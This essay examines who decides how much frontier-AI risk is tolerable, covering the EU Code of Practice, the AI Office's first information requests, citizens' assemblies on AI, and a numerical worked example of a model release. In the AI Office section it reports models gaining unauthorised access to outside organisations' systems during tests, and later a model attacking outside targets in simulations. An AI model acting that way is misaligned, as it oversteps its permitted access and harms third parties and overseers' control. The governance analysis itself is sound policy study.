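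The experts wrote the final text of the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. The discussion was broadly pluralistic, but experts and officials kept control of the result. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 providers that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way.

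### From a list of risks to a decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for models with systemic risk. A provider that signs must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must then complete a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market, and again if something important changes.

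The provider starts by identifying systemic risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others. Examples include discrimination, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm might happen.

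Next, the provider analyses each risk. It gathers general information, perhaps from incident records or expert interviews, and may consult members of the public. It tests the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already passed an assessment, or the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

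The provider compares the results with the acceptance criteria it set in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A provider might define one tier for a model that helps a novice find known software flaws and a higher one for a model that attacks well-protected systems by itself. The provider describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require. When it applies the criteria, it must add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.

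If the provider determines that the risks are acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the provider gives the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. In it, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could invalidate that explanation and how it reached its decision. The provider must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The public learns much less, because providers publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

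### Who sets the tolerable level of risk

Under the Code of Practice, each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and applies them to its own model. The Code sets no common limit, such as a maximum probability of disaster or a maximum number of deaths. It also uses "acceptable" more broadly than Renn does. If a company may sell a model only with strong safeguards and constant monitoring, Renn would call the risk "tolerable".

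The company must write down the criteria, use measurable tiers for the main risks and convince the AI Office that its reasoning is sound. It must also disclose whether anyone outside the company, including a government, influences the decision to proceed, but it may answer that nobody does.

The AI Office can challenge a provider's judgement, but the provider does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model. By contrast, officials must authorise a GM crop before farmers may plant it.

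It makes sense to leave the first decision to the companies, because officials would struggle to set sensible limits for capabilities that did not exist a year earlier, and comparing several companies' criteria may show which ones work. The requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods should also push careless companies to work more as careful ones do. However, better methods only measure a risk more accurately, and companies that agree on the result may still tolerate different levels of risk.

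### The scientific panel and the AI Office

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it believes a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, for example because the model is unusually capable despite being below the computing threshold. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model. It can also designate a model without an alert. Signatories of the Code must consider relevant information from the panel when they list their models' risks.

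The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. These could matter a great deal, because without them officials have to judge a company's decision mainly on evidence the company chose and produced.

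The parts of the system correspond to different styles, with some important departures.

| Part of the system | Who decides | Closest style | Main departure from that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the Code | Independent experts, after wide consultation; officials approve the result | Pluralistic | Critics say a few companies had better access than others |
| Computing threshold | Legislators, in advance | Transparent | It settles which models need an assessment, but not which harms or evidence count |
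| Alerts from the scientific panel | The Commission, after the experts' warning | Decisionist | The Commission can also act without an alert |
| Acceptance criteria | Each provider, in advance | Transparent in form | A company sets them instead of accountable officials, and the public may see only a summary |
| Enforcement | The Commission, through the AI Office | Decisionist | Officials usually start from the company's own assessment |

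The technocratic style has no row of its own, but it has some influence on the Code because specialists largely determine what counts as "state-of-the-art" testing, and therefore what a proper assessment involves.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned model safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

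The safety requests followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests do not establish that anyone broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The requests may also lead to a formal investigation.

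Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the models were still being tested, whereas several duties depend on putting a model on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code supports her reading, since signatories also commit to managing risks during development. But the Code is voluntary, so the AI Office would need to find that obligation in the Act itself before it could fine a company for breaking it.

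In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December 2026 it had apparently not announced a fine, a restriction on a model or a formal proceeding as a result. It is too early to judge the system, particularly since the most important question is what officials will do when they disagree with a company about how much risk is acceptable.

### An American pledge and an international assessment

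The United States took a different approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The EU's Code is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the Act or risk a fine from the Commission. Meta signed the accord but not the Code, which suggests that companies find an unenforceable promise much easier to make. The accord has the advantage of speed, and outside auditors may discover problems that a company has missed. But if an auditor and a company disagree about how much risk is tolerable, the accord gives no public official the authority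 to decide.

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, whose 2026 edition appeared in February, has the narrower purpose of assessing the evidence about general-purpose AI without recommending policies. According to Xavier's summary, it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt poor measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. This resembles the experts' part of the decisionist style, because the report explains the dilemma and leaves governments to decide which mistake would be worse. The report still involves framing choices. It counts job losses and the concentration of power as systemic risks but places malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks, in a separate category, whereas the Code includes large-scale cyberattacks among its compulsory systemic risks.

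### Conflicts that the rules leave open

The list of compulsory risks reflects a choice about whose safety comes first. Every signatory must assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a company may consider discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. This ranking is defensible because an attack could kill thousands of people, though someone harmed by a biased model may reasonably want a different ranking.

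Nobody is responsible for setting a tolerable level of systemic risk for all models combined. Each signatory must consider the overall systemic risk from its own model, so small risks from several companies' models can add up.

People who object to the technology itself have even less chance to influence the decision. One of the Code's stated objectives is to promote the use of trustworthy AI, so its drafters were working out how to make powerful models safe enough. Their task did not include asking whether Europe needs these models, a question Renn would include in the evaluation.

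The AI Office could reduce the conflict over tolerable risk without amending the Act. It could consult the public and then publish the level of each of the four compulsory risks at which it would consider a model unacceptable. Companies could still set stricter limits, and citizens could hold an official responsible for the minimum standard.

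## Citizens' deliberation about AI

If the AI Office wanted to ask the public how much risk it would tolerate, the Office could draw on some experience. Since 2023, companies, universities and public authorities have asked groups of ordinary people to vote on AI or discuss it. The participants have produced usable rules and proposals, but the organisers mostly asked how AI should behave and how people should use it. They did not ask, in any of the exercises described here, whether a company should release a frontier model or how much risk of a catastrophe people would accept.

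### Rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants the public to have more influence over technology, let about a thousand Americans write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The experiment built on Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution".

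A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants got instructions and a page of common questions, then used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

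The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a written principle cannot give a model the means to do so.

To combine the votes, the researchers used software that sorted people into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups:

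Score(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5). The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Because neither group's support can exceed 100%, at least 72% of each group supported every selected statement.

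*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly right. The scoring stopped the larger group, which had almost twice as many members, from outvoting the smaller one, but it did not protect minorities spread across both groups, such as people with an unusual disability.

About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, but the public emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Anthropic published the public's constitution and the results, but it was not obliged to use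 those rules in a product.

### A citizens' assembly in Lausanne

EPFL, the public technical university in Lausanne, organised a longer exercise in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met there for four days. The Federal Statistical Office had provided 7,000 random addresses. Of the people at those addresses, 734 answered a survey and 177 of them volunteered. The organisers chose the 40 by a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position. This partly corrected for the volunteers being better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents.

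The organisers asked the participants to identify the main issues that AI raises, rather than answer one set question, and to write proposals for politicians and society. The participants first heard from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. They then worked in small groups, voted on which issues mattered most, reduced eight clusters of issues to five, and voted again where proposals competed.

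The participants produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, a task force against cybercrime, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In the exit survey, 39 participants gave the final report an average of 10.4 out of 11. EPFL published the proposals as a "working basis" for academic and political reflection, but no authority had to respond to them.

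### Companies ask about AI agents

In the same month, six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) took part in a Stanford University forum on AI agents. The organisers used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In this method, organisers poll a representative sample, give the participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026).

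In the forum, 503 people from the United States and India met online. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?"

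Participants liked agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

The companies welcomed the results but did not announce any changes. Cohere's chief AI officer said they showed the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta hoped the forum would be a model for further discussion. A company may have changed a product without saying so, but the participants cannot check.

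### The questions nobody asked

Other recent deliberations also did not cover the question of release. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that this law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, for example about jobs or housing, and not generative AI. The European Commission convened about 150 randomly selected citizens, who delivered 23 recommendations after three months. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that their subject was the resilience of democracy, with AI only one topic among many. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work.

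The Swiss participants could have raised the question themselves. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but it didn't propose when a developer should have to stop training a model or keep it off the market. Perhaps the participants thought that Switzerland could do little about foreign developers, or cared more about jobs and schools.

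The closest thing to a question about release comes from a survey that involved no discussion. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland, 2025) showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against testing certain AI programs before general use. The government or an approved third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Of the respondents, 79% supported the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. However, it concerned programs that decide on matters such as loans, hiring and medical insurance. Respondents were also not asked how strict the tests should be, although setting the pass mark would be a regulator's most important value judgement.

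In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found in a seven-country survey that citizens generally put safety before innovation and preferred public regulation to company self-regulation. This suggests that many people would want a say in decisions about AI, or at least want officials to have one. But officials cannot tell from a general preference for safety which risks are worth taking.

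In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. In the most ambitious plan, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global assembly on how fast developers should advance frontier AI.

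### Can citizens judge technical risks?

The exercises give sceptics some support. When Huang's team tested Polis without example statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the experiment's scope. Even in the final version, some participants asked for things no constitution could achieve. A few instructions on a website are not enough preparation for a technical decision.

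People who had more information and time did better. The participants in the AI agents forum sensibly distinguished between tasks by how much harm a mistake could do, and they took safeguards into account. But their support for an approval step does not show that it prevents harm, since users may approve everything without reading it. The Swiss assembly mostly proposed institutions and did not estimate any risks.

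The evidence therefore shows that citizens can say which harms matter to them and what protection they would want in return for accepting a risk, but not that they could estimate how likely a model is to evade its safeguards. Ministers could not estimate this either, and in a decisionist system they rely on experts to do so.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour. Assemblies would deliberate about values and how much risk society should bear, while specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because these need quick answers and may involve information that is dangerous to share. An assembly could also limit in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately.

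This division is reasonable, but its two parts cannot be fully separated. An assembly cannot set a useful limit on the risk of a catastrophe unless its members understand how uncertain the experts' estimates are. If the experts disagree, the choice of speakers could decide the outcome, so members would need to hear several sides and be able to call their own witnesses.

### Changing one's mind and reaching agreement

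Deliberation can change people's opinions without bringing them closer together. Suppose half of a group rates a proposal 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8. If everyone's rating rises by one point after a discussion, the average rises from 5 to 6, but the gap between the halves is still six points. If the two halves move to 4 and 6, the gap shrinks to two points, but the average is still 5.

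The Swiss exit survey measured the first kind of effect. On average, participants reported a significantly more favourable view of AI after the four days, in the statistical sense. That shift does not show that they agreed with each other more. Their high rating of the final report is better evidence of agreement, but only about the proposals that remained after the votes.

Participants in the chatbot experiment voted separately and did not discuss the statements, so the agreement it measured did not come from deliberation. Huang and colleagues calculated how divisive each statement was as 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|, which is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if the votes are evenly split. The median was 0.25, so most statements were fairly uncontroversial, and the cut-off removed most of the disputed ones. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between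 the rules, although people who support both free speech and protection from harm may disagree sharply about which should come first.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing people for a group discussion of a policy, and measured the shift in average opinion separately from the distance between each group's most extreme members. Average opinion moved in the same direction under all three. The distance shrank during the discussion by an average of 0.56 points among people who had prepared with an AI system that prompted them to reflect, and by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the other two conditions. This supports the claim that discussion can narrow disagreement and that preparation matters. But the measure depends on only two people in each group, and somebody may give way out of politeness.

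According to *DeliberationBench*, deliberative polling can considerably reduce polarisation on complicated policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to people's identities. In the United States, AI regulation may still be a policy question rather than an identity issue, since Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers in the Maryland survey. That would make it a good subject for deliberation, at least until the parties take opposite sides. Disagreement about whether anyone should build very powerful AI may be harder to reduce, because a compromise on safeguards would not satisfy people who oppose building it.

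### Who is affected by a model used worldwide?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of Americans cannot represent the rest of the world. The AI agents forum added India, and another forum included people from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, the participants from each country deliberated separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. This made it easier for people to take part in their own language, but Nigerians and Turks, for example, could not try to persuade each other.

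Even with a global sample, organisers would have to choose whom it should represent. If they allocated places by population, India and China would have about a third of them. If they counted only a model's users, they would leave out people who have never used it but could suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that it helped to cause. They could also give more places to the countries with the weakest defences. Each option reflects a different view of whose risk counts, so somebody has to justify the choice before the first meeting.

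A global assembly would also have no parliament to turn its proposals into law, as the Bundestag did for the German commission on nuclear waste. Landemore and Tang argue that frontier AI development can be slowed without a single world power to control it. They think the United States and China would both prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but each fears that the other would continue. Evaluators brought in by the developers cannot remove this fear, because they judge the models against risk thresholds the developers wrote. An assembly that all sides trusted as a witness might help, but only if both governments really prefer the slowdown and accept that randomly chosen people are independent.

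### What the sponsor controls

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* asks whether citizens' juries can change how developers build AI or only affirm the technology under discussion. That depends a great deal on what the participants are asked. Anthropic asked for rules for its chatbot, so participants had a say in how the chatbot behaved but not in whether it should exist. The companies behind the AI agents forum asked where users saw the most value in agents, which assumed that agents had value. Companies can legitimately ask such questions about a product, but the answers are not public consent to its release.

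The Swiss participants had more freedom because they chose the issues themselves. But the EPFL AI Center paid for part of the assembly and supplied its main speaker, and one of the proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL listed first among the examples. There is no sign that the organisers pushed for this, and participants rated the organisers' neutrality highly, but an independent organiser would have avoided the suspicion of influence.

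Sponsors also control who may take part, which contributions count as irrelevant and what happens afterwards. They could give up some of this power by letting an independent body choose the experts and write the question, and by letting participants change it. A company that wanted to know whether the public would accept a new model would have to let participants answer no, and it would have to say before they met what it would do if they did.

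## One frontier AI release worked through under each style

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra and wants to release it. The company can offer the model to everyone through its own servers or only to customers it has vetted. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers could copy and run. Or it can keep the model to itself. The company would face the same kinds of disagreement as a real developer.

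### What people would disagree about

People could object to the release for at least five reasons, and better evidence would resolve some of these objections much more easily than others.

| Subject | Question of fact | Question of value | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Would attackers or defenders gain more from the model? | May a release put some organisations at greater risk if it makes most of them safer? | Mixture of technical uncertainty and value conflict |
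| Biological misuse | How much would the model help someone without training? | How much extra weight does a catastrophe deserve? | Mixture, chiefly technical uncertainty and interpretative ambiguity |
| Loss of control | How often would the model exceed its instructions in ordinary use? | How much independence should people give it? | Mixture, chiefly technical uncertainty and interpretative ambiguity |
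| Distribution of benefits and harms | Who would gain and who would lose? | What would be a fair distribution? | Chiefly value conflict |
| Concentration of power | Would the model give its owner or a government a lasting advantage? | How much power should any of them have? | Mixture of technical uncertainty and value conflict |

For cyber misuse, testers can count the software flaws the model finds. They cannot easily predict whether defenders will fix these flaws before attackers use them, because that depends on how quickly thousands of organisations install updates. Even a perfect forecast would leave a value conflict, because a release could reduce total attacks but increase attacks on small hospitals, which may take months to install an update that a large bank installs within a day.

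Assessing biological misuse takes judgment as well as facts, even though hardly anyone disputes that an epidemic would be terrible. People who agree on a small probability of an epidemic may disagree about how much benefit would justify that risk, and they may interpret the same experiment differently. Likewise, for loss of control, two experts can accept that a model attacked outside targets in a certain share of simulations, as the UK AI Security Institute found for Astra, and disagree about whether this reveals a dangerous tendency or mainly reflects an artificial test.

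Economists could forecast which workers would lose their jobs because of the model, but the forecast would not settle whether the company owes them compensation. Concentration of power is hard even to forecast, since it depends on how soon competitors catch up and what the owner does with the advantage.

Officials cannot settle the five disagreements separately, because a measure that helps with one can make another worse. Restricting access to vetted customers makes misuse less likely but gives those customers an advantage over everyone else. Publishing the weights spreads that advantage more widely, including to criminals.

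Someone therefore has to judge the release as a whole, and developers have no established way to do this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed current practice and found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately. Their criteria for accepting the total risk are often missing or implicit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model. Other industries sometimes let one risk increase if they reduce another by at least as much. For an AI model, that could mean accepting more discrimination in return for fewer cyberattacks, and people would first have to agree how much each matters.

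### One laboratory trial, two readings

The largest public experiment on biological misuse shows how one result can support different conclusions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

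The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily account for it.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored.

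A reader who finds the trial reassuring can point to its main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began and so could not choose to suit the data. A worried reader can reply that the trial was too small. Given how few participants succeeded without AI, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, combines the two readings. It reports "some confidence there was not a large effect", but also signs of modest help.

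The wide interval reflects technical uncertainty, which a larger trial could reduce. But even if that trial found that AI made success exactly 1.42 times as likely, one expert could call the effect small because almost everyone still failed, while another could call it serious because millions of people can use the models. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful, so some interpretative ambiguity would remain.

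Experts also disagree about why AI helped so little. Some think laboratory work requires practical skill that people can learn only by doing it, while others think the models were not good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that people could do entirely on a computer, so many participants began the practical work with a plan that could not succeed. According to the analysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The finding about wrong advice weakens the explanation based on practical skill, but nobody knows how many participants would have failed at the bench even with good advice.

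*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in an experiment without laboratory work. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The two experiments' results are compatible, since a model may help a lot with calculations but much less with handling cells.

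The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. So neither the company in the example nor its critics could use the result to show whether a model as capable as Astra is safe or dangerous.

Forecasters who saw the result drew different conclusions from it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the trial ended, the typical forecaster expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. They also asked the forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered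 again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The middle half of the initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. That range became much narrower once the forecasters had seen the result and one another's predictions, but they still disagreed. The median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### An invented example with numbers

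Differences of this size can determine whether a release seems worthwhile. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose releasing the model would bring a benefit of 20 units but might cause a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 units. One expert puts the probability at 0.0001, another at 0.001 and another at 0.01.

The public disagrees about values. Some people count the loss once, so that a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 units is as bad as a certain loss of 10. Others count it ten times, perhaps because nobody could reverse the damage or because many victims would have gained nothing from the model. The net value of the release is:

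Net value = 20 − (weight × probability × 10,000)

| Probability of the catastrophe | Loss counted once | Loss counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 − 1 = +19, release | 20 − 10 = +10, release |
| 0.001 | 20 − 10 = +10, release | 20 − 100 = −80, do not release |
| 0.01 | 20 − 100 = −80, do not release | 20 − 1,000 = −980, do not release |

The value dispute changes the decision only at the middle probability. People who count the loss once should accept the release at any probability below 0.002, while those who count it ten times should accept it only below 0.0002. Both groups should therefore support the release at 0.0001 and oppose it at 0.01. Between the two limits they disagree even if they accept the same estimate, so it is worth finding out whether the probability lies in this range before debating the weight at length.

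The factual dispute matters to every group, because each would release the model under some of the experts' estimates but not others. The method of combining the estimates can also change the decision. The median of the three is 0.001, but the average is 0.0037 because the highest estimate dominates it. For people who count the loss once, the net value of release is +10 with the median and −17 with the average, so this seemingly technical choice determines whether they would release the model.

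The example leaves out a lot. To arrive at 10,000, somebody had to express deaths, money and perhaps lost freedom in the same units. A person who thinks no company should have so much power may refuse to treat that power as one more harm to weigh against the benefit. The table is much more useful for disputes about how much risk to run than for disputes about whether to build such models at all.

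### Who chooses the numbers

The four styles give the choice of probability and weight to different people.

| Style | Who chooses the probability | Who chooses the weight | What the public sees | What happens if no one agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Experts | Experts, usually without saying so | The experts' conclusion and some of the evidence | The experts do more research or adopt the majority's view |
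| Decisionist | Experts | Accountable officials, after the assessment | The assessment, then the officials' decision and reasons | The officials decide and answer for it |
| Pluralistic | Experts, whom the other participants can question | The participants, whose conclusion feeds into the official decision | The arguments, the conclusion and any dissent | The participants use an agreed voting rule, or officials decide |
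| Transparent | Experts, under rules that officials publish in advance | Accountable officials, after the assessment, although they can announce it earlier | The rules, the assessment and the reasons for the decision | The officials decide within their published rules |

In the technocratic style, a panel might adopt the median probability, count the loss once and report that the benefits outweigh the risks. Readers would not know that giving the loss a weight of ten reverses this conclusion. But the style works well here when good evidence puts the probability clearly outside the disputed range, for example at 0.0001 or 0.01. The panel's answer would then be right for both groups, and the panel could reach it without the delay of a public debate.

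In the decisionist style, a minister chooses the weight, but this choice is real only if the experts report all three probabilities. If they report only the average of 0.0037, the minister must reject the release under either weight, and the experts have in effect made the decision. If they report only the median, the minister does not learn that one of them considers the danger ten times greater.

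The pluralistic style lets people explain why they weight the loss as they do. Those who count it ten times may be thinking of victims who would get no compensation, and a compulsory insurance fund might partly satisfy them. But at the middle probability, they could support the release only if they cut that weight from ten to below two. They might more easily agree on a different proposal, such as restricted access.

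In the transparent style, officials decide before the assessment how the experts should deal with disagreement. They might require experts to use the highest credible estimate for any irreversible harm. That rule would stop this release under either weight. The rule is strict, but companies and citizens can see and object to it before anyone knows which model it will stop. If officials waited until they knew the three estimates, they could choose whichever rule led to the decision they wanted.

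People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on what to do if a warning sign appears. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for responding to warning signs with a public authority. The company could promise, for example, to restrict access to biological advice if a new laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a result like this, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters who disagree about how likely such a result is could still support the promise.

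### How the styles cope with AI releases

Developers release new models faster than researchers can study them. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's organisers writes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Every style therefore needs quick tests for individual models, but the transparent style has an advantage because officials can set the framing assumptions once for many releases. Citizens could likewise discuss a whole class of models, which would make the pluralistic style more practical.

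Some of the evidence is secret or dangerous. A full account of a biological test could help an attacker, and a list of newly found software flaws would. Secrecy is hardest for the pluralistic style, since citizens cannot properly judge evidence they are not allowed to see. Experts with security clearance can examine it, which favours the technocratic style, but outsiders then have to trust them. Under the transparent style, officials can still publish the questions, the standard of proof and the reasons for a decision while keeping the dangerous details secret. Even cleared experts may not see enough, as Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who can observe only a model's output miss some risks, while deeper access could expose the developer's secrets.

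A private company currently usually decides whether to release a model, so the decisionist style lacks its accountable official. Renn observes that businesses often reduce risks voluntarily, particularly when the risks affect them directly. A theft from a developer's servers would affect the developer directly, but an epidemic mostly would not. Companies also often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know very little about how companies make that decision. A style that begins with public release may therefore begin too late.

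The effects of a release also cross borders, and a national government may ignore harm to foreigners. Suppose the company's home country receives all 20 units of benefit but would suffer only a tenth of the loss. At the middle probability, its government could count the loss to its own citizens ten times and still get a net value of +10, because ignoring foreigners would exactly cancel the extra weight it gives to a catastrophe. Experts from many countries can agree on a probability, but that doesn't give any of them the authority to decide for the others. Accountable officials have authority only at home, and a citizens' assembly would need members from abroad to represent everyone at risk.

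How much authorities can learn from experience depends on the form of release. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards, suspend users or withdraw the model, although it cannot undo harm already done. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who has copied them can keep using them, remove the safeguards and add new tools. The trial organiser proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between, but only where companies can largely reverse their decisions and the danger in the meantime is tolerable.

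A decisionist official can therefore approve restricted access on incomplete evidence and correct the decision later, but cannot correct a decision to publish the weights. Publication should follow wider debate and stronger evidence. These conditions should not amount to a ban, because published weights let independent researchers study a model and make its users less dependent on one company.
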